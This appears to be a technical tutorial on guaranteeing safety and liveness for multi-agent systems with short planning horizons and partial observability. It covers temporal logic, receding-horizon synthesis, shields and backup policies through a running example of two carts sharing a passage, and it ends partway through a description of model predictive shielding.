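# Guaranteeing long-horizon safety and liveness for multiple agents under partial observability

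## Long requirements, short plans and incomplete information

A multi-agent system is a group of controllers, such as robots, vehicles or programs, that act in a shared environment. Its designers usually want it to meet requirements that have no end date. In a warehouse, for example, robots must never collide, and every delivery point must keep receiving goods. But each robot plans only a few steps ahead, and its sensors cover only part of the floor. Formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its requirements, can sometimes guarantee that the robots will meet theirs despite these limits.

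Plans are short because long ones take a lot of computation. In *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) count the cases for a vehicle on a three-lane road of length L, divided into 3L cells, any of which may hold an obstacle. There are 3L possible vehicle positions and 2^(3L) possible obstacle layouts, so the planner must handle up to 3L × 2^(3L) states. That is about 32 billion states for a road ten cells long, but at most 384 for a planner that looks only two cells ahead. Receding-horizon planning therefore plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first part of the plan, then plans again from the new state. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues warn that a horizon that is too short typically leaves the planner with a problem it cannot solve.

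### Two carts and a passage

A small example shows most of the difficulties. Two carts share a one-lane passage of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. Cart A waits at the left end and crosses to the right, while cart B waits at the right end and crosses to the left. After leaving the passage at the far end, each cart returns to its starting point in one more step, on its own loop. The carts crash if they land in the same cell or try to swap neighbouring cells.

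A *state* is a complete description of the system at one moment, which here means where each cart is and whether they have crashed. At every step each cart picks an *action*, either waiting or moving, and the two actions together take the system to its next state. A run's *trace* is the infinite sequence of states it produces. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) repeat the final state of any run that stops for ever, so that every run has an infinite trace.

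An *observation* is what an agent's sensors detect of the state. Suppose each cart can detect only whether the next cell is free. Cart A, waiting at the left end, then gets the same reading whether the passage is empty or cart B is in cell 2, 3 or 4. A *strategy* is a rule that determines an agent's next action from its past observations and actions. If two situations have given cart A the same history, its strategy must choose the same action in both, even if entering is harmless in only one of them.

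Sometimes a strategy can do without the missing information. Suppose cart A enters at steps 1, 9, 17 and so on, and cart B enters at steps 5, 13, 21 and so on. Cart A occupies the passage during steps 1 to 4 and is back at its own end at step 5, just as cart B moves into cell 4. This timetable would work even for blind carts, but it requires that their clocks agree and that neither cart is ever late. If cart A loses a single step, it is still in cell 4 at step 5, when cart B arrives there.

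The standard model for such problems is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, set it out, it consists of:

- a set of agents, a set of states, and a set of actions for each agent;
- the probability δ(s′ | s, a) that joint action a takes the system from state s to state s′;
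- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability that the agents receive a given combination of them after joint action a has led to s′;
- one reward r(s, a), which all the agents share, with a discount factor that sets the weight of later rewards;
- a probability distribution over initial states.

Agent i's local history is the alternating list of its own observations and actions. Its policy πᵢ gives the probability of each action based on that history, or on the latest observation alone if the agent has no memory. A designer may choose all the policies together, but each agent then carries out its own. The carts fit this model, with a reward for each completed crossing. For endless runs, however, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a good enough joint policy exists.

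### Requirements on an endless run

Rewards add up over a trace, but a *specification* is stricter and sorts traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Specifications are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then"). Let *crash* be true in any state where the carts have crashed, and let *doneA* and *doneB* be true in any state where cart A or cart B, respectively, has just come round its loop after a crossing.

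| Formula | Holds on a trace when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p | p holds at the next step | *B in cell 1* → X *doneB*: if cart B is in its last cell now, it has finished one step later |
| F p | p holds now or at some later step | F *doneA*: cart A completes a crossing some day |
| G p | p holds now and at every later step | G ¬*crash*: the carts never crash |
| p U q | q holds at some step, and p at every step before it | *B waiting* U *doneA*: cart B waits until cart A has crossed |

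"Until" is the basic operator here. F p is short for "true U p", and G p for "not F not p". The operators also nest, and the most useful combination is GF p: at every step, p still lies somewhere ahead, so p holds infinitely often. The full requirement on the carts is then

G ¬*crash* ∧ GF *doneA* ∧ GF *doneB*.

The choice of *doneA* matters because a cart able to stop could satisfy "cart A is in cell 4 infinitely often" by driving to cell 4 once and parking there.

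The first part of this requirement is a *safety property*, which requires that something bad never happens. The other two are *liveness properties*, which require that something good eventually happens or keeps happening. Alpern and Schneider defined the distinction precisely. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning, such as one in which the carts crash, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies it. For example, "cart A crosses infinitely often" can still be satisfied after cart A has stood still for a million steps.

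They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L contain every trace except those in S but not in P. The traces in both S and L are then exactly those in P, and the rest of the proof shows that L is a liveness property. For example, the formula *B waiting* U *doneA* splits into "cart B never sets off before cart A has crossed" and "cart A eventually crosses". Proving the safety part requires an invariance argument, and proving the liveness part requires a well-foundedness argument.

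"Cart A completes a crossing at least once every 20 steps" is a safety property, even though it sounds like progress, because 20 steps without a crossing are enough to show that it has failed. Alpern and Schneider also list freedom from deadlock, where each party waits for the other to move, as a safety property. They list freedom from starvation, where one party waits forever while others carry on, as a liveness property.

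### What the agents do not control

A requirement may be impossible to guarantee because of what other agents can do. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues treat the search for a strategy as a game in which the environment tries to falsify the specification and the system tries to satisfy it. A specification is *realizable* if some strategy satisfies it whatever the environment does within the assumptions made about it. In their example, an autonomous vehicle has to turn left across the path of an oncoming one. The autonomous vehicle must eventually reach cell 9, on the far side, and the two vehicles must never be in cell 4 together. At each step the oncoming vehicle may stay where it is or move up one cell. From cell 2 it can reach cell 4 in two steps, and the model allows it to stay there forever, so no strategy guarantees that the autonomous vehicle gets across.

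The turn can be guaranteed under an *environment assumption*, a condition on everything the controlled agents do not control. If the oncoming vehicle visits cell 6, beyond the junction, infinitely often, then the autonomous vehicle can wait until the oncoming vehicle is in cell 5 or 6, and go. The guarantee is now an implication, "if the assumption holds, the requirement holds", so it guarantees nothing if the assumption fails. The assumption is also a liveness property, so no finite wait, even an hour at the junction, can prove it false.

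What counts as the environment depends on which carts the designer programs. If the designer programs only cart A, cart B is part of the environment, and "cart B does not park in the passage forever" is an assumption. The same condition becomes a requirement if the designer programs both carts, and the environment then includes only things like slipping wheels and faulty sensors.

### Filtering actions

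Many agents learn their behaviour by trial and error, and learned strategies are hard to prove things about. A *shield* avoids the need for a proof about the strategy by letting the agent choose only among actions shown to preserve safety. Yang and Yoshida write it as a function from each state to a set of safe actions. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a shield depends on the agent's inputs and outputs, a model of the environment and the specification, but not on how the learning algorithm works inside. However, somebody has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and when.

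Having two agents adds a further difficulty, which *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates with a single choice. Each agent picks 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both pick 1. Here, 1 can stand for a cart entering the passage. A filter that allows an agent only those actions that are safe whatever the other agent does must forbid 1 to both, so the carts never crash but neither can enter the passage.

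Yang and Yoshida measured how often this kind of caution can keep agents from reaching their targets. They put two agents that move at random on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles. Without a shield, the probability of a collision was 72.7 per cent. They tested two shields with agents that observe everything within two cells of themselves, and both reduced that probability to zero. Both agents reached their targets in only 5.1 per cent of cases under the more cautious shield, which often holds the agents where they are, and in 92.9 per cent under the more permissive one. A collision count alone would not have shown this difference. Their count also includes only agents that end up in the same cell, so it would miss two agents that collide while swapping cells.

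### How strong a guarantee

"Guaranteed" has at least three meanings in this field. The strictest is that the specification holds on every trace the system can produce. Adalat and colleagues use this meaning, counting a joint policy as safe only if all the executions it can generate satisfy the formula.

A weaker guarantee is that the specification holds with probability one. Suppose a cart's wheels slip one time in ten, and a cart that slips stays where it is. In one possible trace, cart A slips at every step forever, so "cart A crosses infinitely often" fails under the strict reading. But the probability of n slips in a row is (1/10)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, so a cart that has a clear passage and keeps trying will cross infinitely often with probability one. This is often the strongest liveness guarantee that physical machinery can meet. For safety, the weaker guarantee is equivalent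 to the strict one in a model with finitely many states, because a crash takes finitely many steps, each with positive probability, so any possible crash has a probability above zero.

A guarantee with probability above a bound, say 99 per cent, is weaker still, and whether it holds depends heavily on the length of the run. If each crossing has an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of a crash, the bound is met for ten crossings but not for eleven. The chance of getting through a thousand crossings without a crash is about 37 per cent, and over an endless run it is zero. Such a bound therefore needs either a stated period or a risk that keeps falling.

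### Why looking further ahead is not enough

Now suppose both carts can see the whole passage. Before each joint move, a safety check looks m steps ahead and allows the move if some continuation of that length avoids a crash. How large does m have to be?

In the first case, the carts can wait at their own ends but cannot stop or reverse once inside. If both enter at step 1, cart A into cell 1 and cart B into cell 4, they reach cells 2 and 3 at step 2 and crash at step 3, when they have to swap cells. A check with m = 2 allows both carts to enter and detects the crash only when neither cart can avoid it. A check with m = 3 prevents them from both entering at step 1.

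In a passage of 2k cells, cart A is in cell j after j steps and cart B is in cell 2k + 1 − j. After k steps they are in adjacent cells, k and k + 1, and they crash at step k + 1. The check therefore needs k + 1 steps of lookahead, or 51 for a passage of 100 cells. Simultaneous entry is the worst case, because if one cart enters later, the gap between them is smaller and the crash comes sooner. A horizon of k + 1 steps therefore keeps the carts safe in this passage, but it is too short for a passage with two more cells.

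Giving the carts brakes, so that they can stop inside the passage but still cannot reverse, leaves the safety check unable to prevent deadlock. The check now lets both carts enter for every value of m, because "both stop" is a crash-free plan over any horizon. The carts roll forward to cells 2 and 3 and stay there facing each other, which avoids a crash but blocks the passage permanently.

This is consistent with the definition of liveness, under which every finite sequence of states can be continued in a way that satisfies the property. The definition allows any continuation, including one in which cart A jumps over cart B. Real carts cannot do that, so once both had entered at step 1, the liveness requirement could no longer be met, although no formula in the specification had yet been violated or would be violated at any particular moment.

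A designer who notices this can add a rule that the two carts must never be in the passage together. Checking a single step is then enough to enforce the rule, with or without brakes, in a passage of any length. Such a rule is an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. It doesn't guarantee that each cart crosses. Both carts can wait at their ends forever, or cart A can keep crossing while cart B never does, so the system must also measure progress and ensure that each cart gets a turn. The rule also requires each cart to have information about whether the passage is empty, and a cart that can detect only the next cell lacks that information.

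The carts raise two questions. The first is what a designer must add to a plan of a few steps so that a chain of such plans satisfies a requirement on the whole endless run. The second is what the agents must be able to see, whose interests they must serve, and how far they must keep to their part and report truthfully for the result to hold.

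## Building a lasting guarantee from short plans

To get the two carts across without a crash, the designer needs a measure of how far the system is from its goal, and each short plan has to reduce that measure without letting the carts share the passage. *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning* (Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray, 2010) presents a general way to do this. It splits one large synthesis problem (automatically constructing a strategy from a specification) into many small ones, whose solutions, carried out one after another, satisfy a specification on the endless run. The method is for a single controller that observes the whole state.

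### A form of specification that is cheaper to solve

Synthesis from an arbitrary LTL formula can take time that is doubly exponential in the formula's length. The method therefore accepts only specifications in a restricted form called GR(1), short for General Reactivity of rank 1. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, define it as a game with this winning condition:

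(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

Each p and each q is a condition on a single state. The p's are things the environment must keep doing, such as the oncoming vehicle clearing the junction, and the q's are goals the system must keep reaching. Control problems also need a starting condition and safety conditions, so the full specification is

φ = (ψ_init ∧ G ψ_e ∧ GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (G ψ_s ∧ GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ).

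Here ψ_init describes the initial states, ψ_e limits what the environment can do in one step, and ψ_s is what the system must never violate.

With m assumptions, n goals and N states, an algorithm can solve such a game in time proportional to nmN³. Bloem and colleagues give a bound that is only quadratic in N, but they count symbolic steps, each of which handles a whole set of states at once. Both bounds are far better than doubly exponential. However, each extra road cell that may hold an obstacle roughly doubles N, which multiplies the cubic bound by about eight.

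The implication in φ also leaves a loophole, because the system can satisfy it by making the left side false. In the left turn across traffic, if the model forbids the oncoming vehicle from driving into a stationary one, the autonomous vehicle can park in the junction forever. The oncoming vehicle then never clears the junction, so the assumption fails and the formula is true even though neither vehicle gets across. Some GR(1) algorithms exclude such strategies, without increasing asymptotic complexity, by requiring the system always to leave the environment a way to meet its liveness assumptions.

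### Sets, intermediate goals and an invariant

Consider a specification with one goal, q. The designer supplies the following:

- **Sets W₀, W₁, …, W_M** that together cover all the states. W₀ contains only states where q holds. A partial order ≺ ranks the sets, with W₀ below all the others. The order is partial because some sets may be incomparable, like stretches of two different roads that both lead to the goal.
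- **A map ℱ** (in script, to keep it apart from the operator F) that gives each set its intermediate goal. For every set except W₀, ℱ(W_i) must lie strictly below W_i. The designer may choose ℱ(W₀) freely, since the goal is already reached there.
- **A condition Φ** on states, which must hold in every state that satisfies ψ_init.

For each set there is then a short-horizon specification, in which s stands for the current state:

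Ψ_i = (s ∈ W_i ∧ Φ ∧ G ψ_e ∧ GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (G ψ_s ∧ GF (s ∈ ℱ(W_i)) ∧ G Φ)

In words, if the system starts in W_i with Φ true and the assumptions about the environment hold, the system stays safe, reaches the intermediate goal and keeps Φ true throughout.

Ψ_i is a formula over infinite traces, but its horizon is short because ℱ(W_i) is close to W_i. Synthesis needs to consider only the states the system may pass through between them, so it can ignore an obstacle three streets away. The formula requires infinitely many visits to ℱ(W_i) only because GR(1) goals have that form, and the method uses only the first visit.

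At run time the system works as follows:

1. Observe the state and find a set W_i that contains it.
2. Follow a strategy that satisfies Ψ_i.
3. As soon as the state enters some W_k below W_i, switch to a strategy for Ψ_k.
4. On reaching W₀, take up the next goal, which has its own sets and its own map but shares Φ. After the last goal, return to the first.

Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray divide this work among three programs. A goal generator picks the intermediate goal, a trajectory planner solves the short problem, and a continuous controller steers the physical vehicle from one cell to the next. Their earlier design, in *Receding horizon temporal logic planning for dynamical systems* (2009), had only a discrete planner above the continuous controller. *Receding Horizon Control for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2010) describes the three-part design and a mechanism for responding to failures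 that occur when the real system departs from its model. The guarantee holds for the physical vehicle only if the continuous controller can carry out every transition the planner may choose.

### Why the short guarantees add up

The central theorem is that if every Ψ_i is realizable, the run-time procedure satisfies φ. The proof treats safety and liveness separately.

φ is trivially true of any run in which its left side fails, so we only need to consider runs in which the left side holds. At the start, ψ_init gives Φ, and the state lies in some W_i, so the left side of Ψ_i also holds. While the system follows its strategy for Ψ_i, both ψ_s and Φ hold at every step, so when it switches, the state lies in W_k and Φ is still true. The environment assumptions have the form "always" and "infinitely often", so they also hold on every suffix of the trace. The left side of Ψ_k therefore holds at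 the switch, and the same argument applies again. By induction, ψ_s and Φ hold for the whole run.

This step implicitly requires that the environment can always continue within its assumptions. Breaking ψ_s before the next switch would normally violate Ψ_i, but a strategy could still satisfy Ψ_i if it then forced the environment to break an assumption. This is another reason to exclude strategies like parking in the junction.

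For liveness, suppose the state is in W_i and i is not 0. The system must eventually reach ℱ(W_i), because otherwise it would follow the same strategy forever and violate the clause GF (s ∈ ℱ(W_i)). The state may pass through higher sets on the way, but the system changes strategy only when it arrives in a lower one. Each switch therefore moves strictly down the order, and since there are only M + 1 sets, the system reaches W₀ after at most M switches. It has then reached the current goal and starts on the next. Because the system cycles through the goals and reaches each one in finitely many steps, it reaches every goal infinitely often. With a single goal, the state either remains in W₀ or leaves it and descends again.

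The clause G Φ carries safety from one plan to the next. Without it, a safe plan could still end in a state where the next plan has no solution, such as the two carts braked face to face. Liveness comes from the clause GF (s ∈ ℱ(W_i)) together with the order on the sets. Without that order, ℱ could send W₁ to W₂ and W₂ back to W₁, and the system would reach every intermediate goal but never the final one.

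### A road network of 282 cells

Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray applied the method to an autonomous vehicle driving through a road network of 282 cells, any of which may hold an obstacle. Multiplying vehicle positions by obstacle layouts, as for the three-lane road, gives the full problem

282 × 2²⁸² ≈ 2 × 10⁸⁷ states.

No computer can list that many states. The short problems had at most 4,608 states each, from the same count applied to a stretch of nine cells (9 × 2⁹ = 4,608). One synthesis took about 1.5 seconds on the hardware of the time. Cubing the two state counts gives about 10¹¹ for a short problem and 10²⁶² for the full one.

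The theorem requires every Ψ_i to be realizable, including those for stretches of road that the vehicle may never visit, so the designer has to check all of them. The number of checks grows with the number of sets, but the size of each check depends only on the stretch it covers. Adding a tenth cell to a stretch would raise its count from 4,608 to 10,240, which is a strong reason to keep intermediate goals close.

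As with the left turn, the result also needs assumptions about the environment. Here, they rule out obstacles that permanently block the only road to a goal.

### What the method can miss

The method is incomplete, meaning it can fail on a specification that some strategy satisfies. Suppose a road forks into two branches that both lead to the goal, and obstacles may permanently block either branch but never both. A vehicle that can see both branches from the fork can take an open one, so the full specification is realizable. But if the intermediate goal under ℱ is a stretch of the left branch, no strategy can reach it when that branch is blocked, so the corresponding Ψ_i is unrealizable. The designer can fix this case by choosing a set that covers both branches. In general, though, the designer cannot tell from an unrealizable Ψ_i whether the specification is impossible or the sets, the map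 or Φ were badly chosen.

*Online Horizon Selection in Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning* (Raman, Fält and colleagues, 2015) made the method less conservative by allowing several intermediate goals for one short problem, and invariants that depend on the goal. A vehicle at the fork could then aim for whichever branch is open.

Finding Φ is usually the hard part, and it takes knowledge of the domain. A Φ that is too weak admits states from which some short problem has no solution, while one that is too strong excludes an initial state or is impossible for the system to maintain. For a fixed choice of sets and map, a computer can help by searching for Φ. It starts with Φ = true, excludes the states from which a short problem has no solution, and tries again, because the stronger Φ is harder to maintain and may make further states fail. The search succeeds when every Ψ_i is realizable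 and fails if it excludes an initial state. For the carts, it would exclude the states in which they face each other inside the passage. Someone who knows how carts move can write that rule down at once, and for large systems such knowledge may be the only practical way to get a Φ short enough to use.

### Replanning at every step

The procedure above follows one strategy until the state enters a lower set. Many receding-horizon controllers instead replan at every step, which lets them react faster but creates a new way to fail.

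Suppose cart A waits at its end beside an empty passage and plans six steps ahead. A crossing, including the loop back, takes five steps, so "wait one step, then cross" is a valid plan that completes a crossing. After cart A waits one step, the situation is the same as before, so the planner may produce the same plan again at every later step. The cart would then never enter the passage, even though every plan includes a completed crossing.

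Real vehicles can also fail to make progress even when each part of their software works as intended. In *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a vehicle that must make a tight turn near a concrete barrier. A steering controller limits how fast the steering angle can change at low speed, so the vehicle drifts off its planned path and towards the barrier. A safety system then brakes, and at the lower speed the steering limit becomes even stricter. The vehicle can end up stuck at the corner, lurching in the middle of an intersection. The cause was an unlucky choice of parameters for the geometry of the planned paths.

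A planner that replans from scratch at every step needs a constraint that ties each new plan to the previous one. *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Control for Finite Deterministic Systems* (Ding, Lazar and Belta, 2012) provides one for a robot that collects rewards while carrying out an LTL task. The rewards change over time, and the robot can observe only those nearby.

They begin by translating the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads a trace step by step and accepts it if it can pass through certain accepting states infinitely often while reading. Such an automaton exists for every LTL formula. Its state records how much of the task is done. For the carts, it would record whose crossing is due next, which their positions alone do not show. The *product automaton* pairs each state of the system with each state of the Büchi automaton, and a transition in the product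 is a step that both can make together. A run of the system satisfies the formula exactly when a matching run of the product visits accepting states infinitely often.

From some accepting states, the product can never reach an accepting state again. Ding and colleagues discard these by keeping the largest set of accepting states from each of which the product can reach that set again. For every product state p, they then compute V(p), the length of the shortest path from p to that set, or infinity if there is no path. From any state where V is finite and above zero, at least one transition leads to a state with a lower V.

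At each step the controller picks the N-step plan with the highest visible reward, subject to one of these constraints:

- If V is above zero now and the previous plan contained no state with V = 0, the new plan must end at a lower V than the previous plan did.
- If V is above zero now and the previous plan first reached V = 0 at its i-th state, the new plan must reach V = 0 at its (i − 1)-th state.
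- If V is zero now, the new plan need only end at a finite V.

If the problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step, a property known as recursive feasibility. If the previous plan contained no state with V = 0, the controller can drop the step it has just carried out, keep the rest and add a transition that lowers V. If the previous plan did reach V = 0, its remaining steps reach it one step sooner. Because V takes only finitely many values, its value at the end of successive plans cannot keep falling forever, so some plan must reach V = 0. From then on, each new plan reaches it in fewer steps than the last, until the controller gets there.

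If V = 0 when cart A next completes a crossing, this countdown rules out the endless waiting. The plan "wait, then cross" reaches V = 0 at its sixth state, so the next plan must reach it at the fifth, and cart A has to set off at once. The constraint still allows detours, because V at the robot's current position may rise for a while as long as the ends of its plans keep getting closer to V = 0.

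Ding and colleagues tested the controller on a grid of 100 points. The robot had to keep visiting a base, a survey point and a recharging point in order while avoiding unsafe points. The automaton had 12 states, so its product with the grid had 1,200. With a horizon of four steps, each decision took one to three seconds on a laptop. In a run of 100 steps, the robot reached an accepting state after 55 steps. It also collected more reward than it did under an earlier controller that finished each plan before making another, because it reacted sooner to new rewards.

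Unlike the method of Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray, Ding and colleagues' method accepts any LTL formula and does not require the designer to supply Φ, since an infinite V already marks the states to avoid. But it assumes a deterministic system in which the controller, not the environment, decides every transition. It also computes the whole product and all values of V in advance, in time that grows with the square of the number of product states plus the cube of the number of accepting ones, which is infeasible for 10⁸⁷ states. Ding and colleagues use a short horizon to make choosing among rewards easier, while Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray use one to shrink the synthesis problem.

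Choosing the best visible reward at each step also gives no guarantee about long-run rewards. Svoreňová, Černá and Belta (2013), in *Optimal Receding Horizon Control for Finite Deterministic Systems with Temporal Logic Constraints*, obtained a long-run guarantee by replacing rewards with penalties whose probabilities are known. Their task, specified by a temporal logic formula, includes visiting certain places infinitely often, and they minimise the expected average penalty between visits. One algorithm computes an optimal strategy in advance. A second improves on it during the run by using the penalties the robot can see and simulating the next few time units. Both satisfy the formula and achieve the optimal expected average, but the second incurred lower penalties in actual runs.

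### The two carts under one controller

Now let one controller observe and command both carts. The goals are *doneA* and *doneB*, and the invariant is

Φ = ¬*crash* ∧ ¬(*A in passage* ∧ *B in passage*).

It holds at the start, when both carts wait at their ends. To maintain it, the controller lets a cart enter only if the passage is empty and never sends both in at once.

While the controller pursues *doneA*, it measures progress by the number of successful moves still needed:

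| Situation | Moves left until *doneA* | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Cart A has just come round its loop | 0 | take up *doneB* |
| Cart A is in cell a | 5 − a | A moves, B waits |
| The passage is empty and cart A is at its end | 5 | A enters, B waits |
| Cart B is in cell b and cart A is at its end | 5 + b | B moves, A waits |

W_j is the set of states with j moves left, for j from 0 to 9, and ℱ(W_j) is W_{j−1}. States that violate Φ can go into any set, because Ψ_i places no requirement on runs that start there. The measure for *doneB* is symmetric: b moves if cart B is in cell b, 5 if the passage is empty, and 10 − a if cart A is in cell a. The controller has to remember which crossing it is pursuing, because two carts waiting at their ends look the same regardless of which one crossed last.

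Each command keeps Φ true and, if the wheels grip, reduces the measure by one. Cart A therefore completes a crossing within nine successful moves, cart B completes one after five more, and the two alternate forever. In a passage of L cells, the measure starts no higher than 2L + 1, and a one-step plan is enough however large L is.

If the wheels can slip, the guarantee requires assuming that each cart's wheels grip infinitely often. A slip leaves the measure unchanged, and the controller repeats its command. If slips are independent and occur with probability one in ten, as before, the assumption holds with probability one, so the crossings also happen with probability one.

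Slipping is also why the carts wait for an empty passage. The eight-step timetable for blind carts fails if a cart loses a single step. Waiting makes the round ten steps long, but Φ then holds despite any slip.

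## Backup plans and end conditions for continuously moving agents

So far, the two carts have moved from cell to cell. A real cart's position and speed vary continuously, and a fast cart needs room to stop. Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray left such motion to a separate controller beneath the discrete planner. The alternative is to plan the motion a few steps ahead and require every plan to end in a state from which the designer already knows how to continue. This end condition replaces Φ, which kept a short plan from ending where the next one had no solution.

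### Requirements with a margin

Requirements on continuous motion must specify distances and times, and signal temporal logic (STL) can express both. Its basic statements have the form μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ is a function of the state x, and its temporal operators have time bounds. F[0,4] p holds if p holds at some step from now to four steps ahead, and G[0,4] p holds if p holds at all of those steps.

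Every STL formula also has a *robustness value*, which measures the margin by which a trace satisfies or violates it. The rules for calculating it follow the structure of the formula:

- for μ(x) ≥ 0, the value is μ(x);
- for "not p", it is the value of p with the sign reversed;
- for "p and q", it is the smaller of the two values;
- for G[a,b] p, it is the smallest value of p in the interval, and for F[a,b] p the largest.

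Suppose cart A has four steps to come within 1 metre of a loading point at position 10 m, and must always stay at least 2 metres behind another moving cart, B.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of cart A (m) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9.4 | 11 |
| 1 − distance to the loading point | −9 | −6 | −3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Position of cart B (m) | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13.3 |
| Gap − 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

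The "eventually" part has the value 0.4, the largest number in its row, and the "always" part has the value 0.3, the smallest in its row. The whole requirement therefore has robustness 0.3. It still holds if a disturbance changes each of the two distances by less than 0.3 metres at every step. If the final gap had been 1.5 metres, the robustness would have been −0.5, a negative value that indicates a violation.

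The *horizon* of a formula is the number of future steps needed to evaluate it, which is four here. Nested bounds add up, so G[0,20] F[0,30] p has a horizon of 50.

### Ending where a safe step is known

A planner that only forbids collisions within its next N steps can choose a plan that ends at full speed one metre from a wall. At some later step, it will have no safe plan left. Ding and colleagues prevented this by constraining the distance V, which secured recursive feasibility, meaning that a planner with a safe plan at one step will also have one at the next.

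For continuous motion, the usual way to obtain it is to require every plan to end in a *terminal set*. Each state in this set must have a permitted, safe step that leads to a state in the set. The simplest example is the set of all states in which the vehicles are at rest and not touching, since vehicles at rest can stay where they are.

Suppose the current plan has inputs u₀, …, u_{N−1} and ends in a state x_N in the terminal set. After applying u₀, the controller can keep u₁, …, u_{N−1} and append the known safe step from x_N. This gives another N-step plan that avoids collisions and ends in the terminal set, so the new problem has a solution. The same argument applies at every later step, so the controller always has a valid plan available, though it may use a better one.

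The argument assumes the vehicle ends up exactly where the model predicts. If a gust of wind pushes it elsewhere, the rest of the old plan may no longer be safe. The argument also assumes the controller knows the state, but a controller working from partial readings does not.

### Tasks that recur without end

A terminal set of vehicles at rest protects safety but doesn't ensure that the team makes progress. *Distributed Sequential Receding Horizon Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (Vlahakis, Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2023) uses an end condition that protects both. It considers specifications of the form G[0,∞) φ, where φ is an STL task with a horizon of N steps. The team must complete φ within its time bounds, counted from every step.

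For the carts, φ could be F[0,9] *doneA* ∧ F[0,9] *doneB*, which requires each cart to cross within every ten consecutive states. The endless specification is a safety property, like "a crossing at least once every 20 steps", but it also implies that each cart crosses infinitely often. By setting a deadline, the designer can prove progress with the same kind of argument used to prove that the carts never crash.

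At each step, the planner starts from the current joint state x₀ and chooses the states x₁, …, x_{N+1}. Besides the usual limits on motion, Vlahakis and colleagues impose these constraints:

- **Past and future together.** Every stretch of N + 1 consecutive states that begins in the recorded past and ends in the plan must satisfy φ. A new plan therefore cannot break a task that began earlier.
- **The plan itself.** The stretch from x₀ to x_N must satisfy φ, and so must the stretch from x₁ to x_{N+1}.
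- **Rotations.** Each of these two stretches must still satisfy φ after the planner moves any number of states from its front to its back, keeping their order.
- **The end condition.** From x_N, some permitted input must take the whole team back to x₀ in one step.

The end condition comes from *backward reachability*, which means computing the states that can reach a given target. Here the target is the current state and one step backwards is enough, so the designer does not have to construct a permanent terminal set in advance. If nonlinear motion makes even this one-step set hard to compute, the planner can instead require x_{N+1} = x₀, which is simpler but stricter.

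Together, the constraints make the plan a loop, x₀ → x₁ → … → x_N → x₀, which the team could repeat forever while satisfying φ from every step. After the first move, the team is at x₁, and the same loop started from there, x₁, …, x_N, x₀, x₁, solves the new planning problem. As before, the new plan extends the old one by a step, but here that step leads back to x₀, the state the team has just left. The ten-step round in which carts A and B take turns is a loop of this kind with N = 9, since any ten consecutive states contain one *doneA* and one *doneB*.

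The team doesn't have to follow the loop, because it replans at every step. But it must always be *able* to return to its current state, including its speeds, and this requirement excludes some reasonable tasks. For example, if each robot has a battery that it cannot recharge, no plan that uses power can form a loop.

### Taking turns to replan

Planning for the whole team at once becomes computationally demanding as the team grows, so Vlahakis and colleagues split φ into parts that each concern one agent or a group of agents. Each agent then plans only its own motion, considering only the parts of φ that involve it and holding the other agents' announced plans fixed.

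Two agents that share a part of φ never replan at the same step, so while one replans, the other continues along its existing loop. The replanning agent can always keep its own existing loop, which is known to fit the others' loops, so its planning problem has a solution. The proof assumes that the agents start with a joint solution, that no agent's inputs affect another's motion, that neighbours exchange predicted trajectories at every step, and that every agent moves as it announced.

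In a simulation, three agents patrolled a 10-by-10 area. From every step, each agent had to visit both of its regions between 10 and 30 steps later. After one joint solution, agent 2 replanned at some steps and agents 1 and 3 replanned together at others. Agents 1 and 3 could replan together because the specification required them to avoid agent 2 but not each other.

Vlahakis and colleagues report that the team satisfied the recurring task and kept patrolling for 80 steps under random disturbances to its speeds. Without the end condition, it could not complete the task within its acceleration limits. However, they also say that the robustness value stayed nonnegative only "for most of the simulation period", referring to both the disturbed and undisturbed runs. A negative value means that the team missed a requirement. The theorem rules this out in undisturbed runs but does not cover disturbed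 ones.

### Checking one action against a backup policy

Many robots use a learned controller that makes no explicit plan, so designers cannot constrain a plan's final state. They can use a backup policy instead. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a comparative review, defines this as a controller that brings the system into a chosen set from surrounding states within a fixed time, without breaking the safety condition on the way, and keeps it there once inside.

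Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, builds a shield from such a policy. At every step, it works as follows:

1. Simulate the learned controller's proposed action to find the next state.
2. From that state, simulate the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation stays safe and reaches the chosen set, the next state is *recoverable*, and the robot carries out the proposed action.
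4. Otherwise, the robot carries out the backup policy's action for one step.

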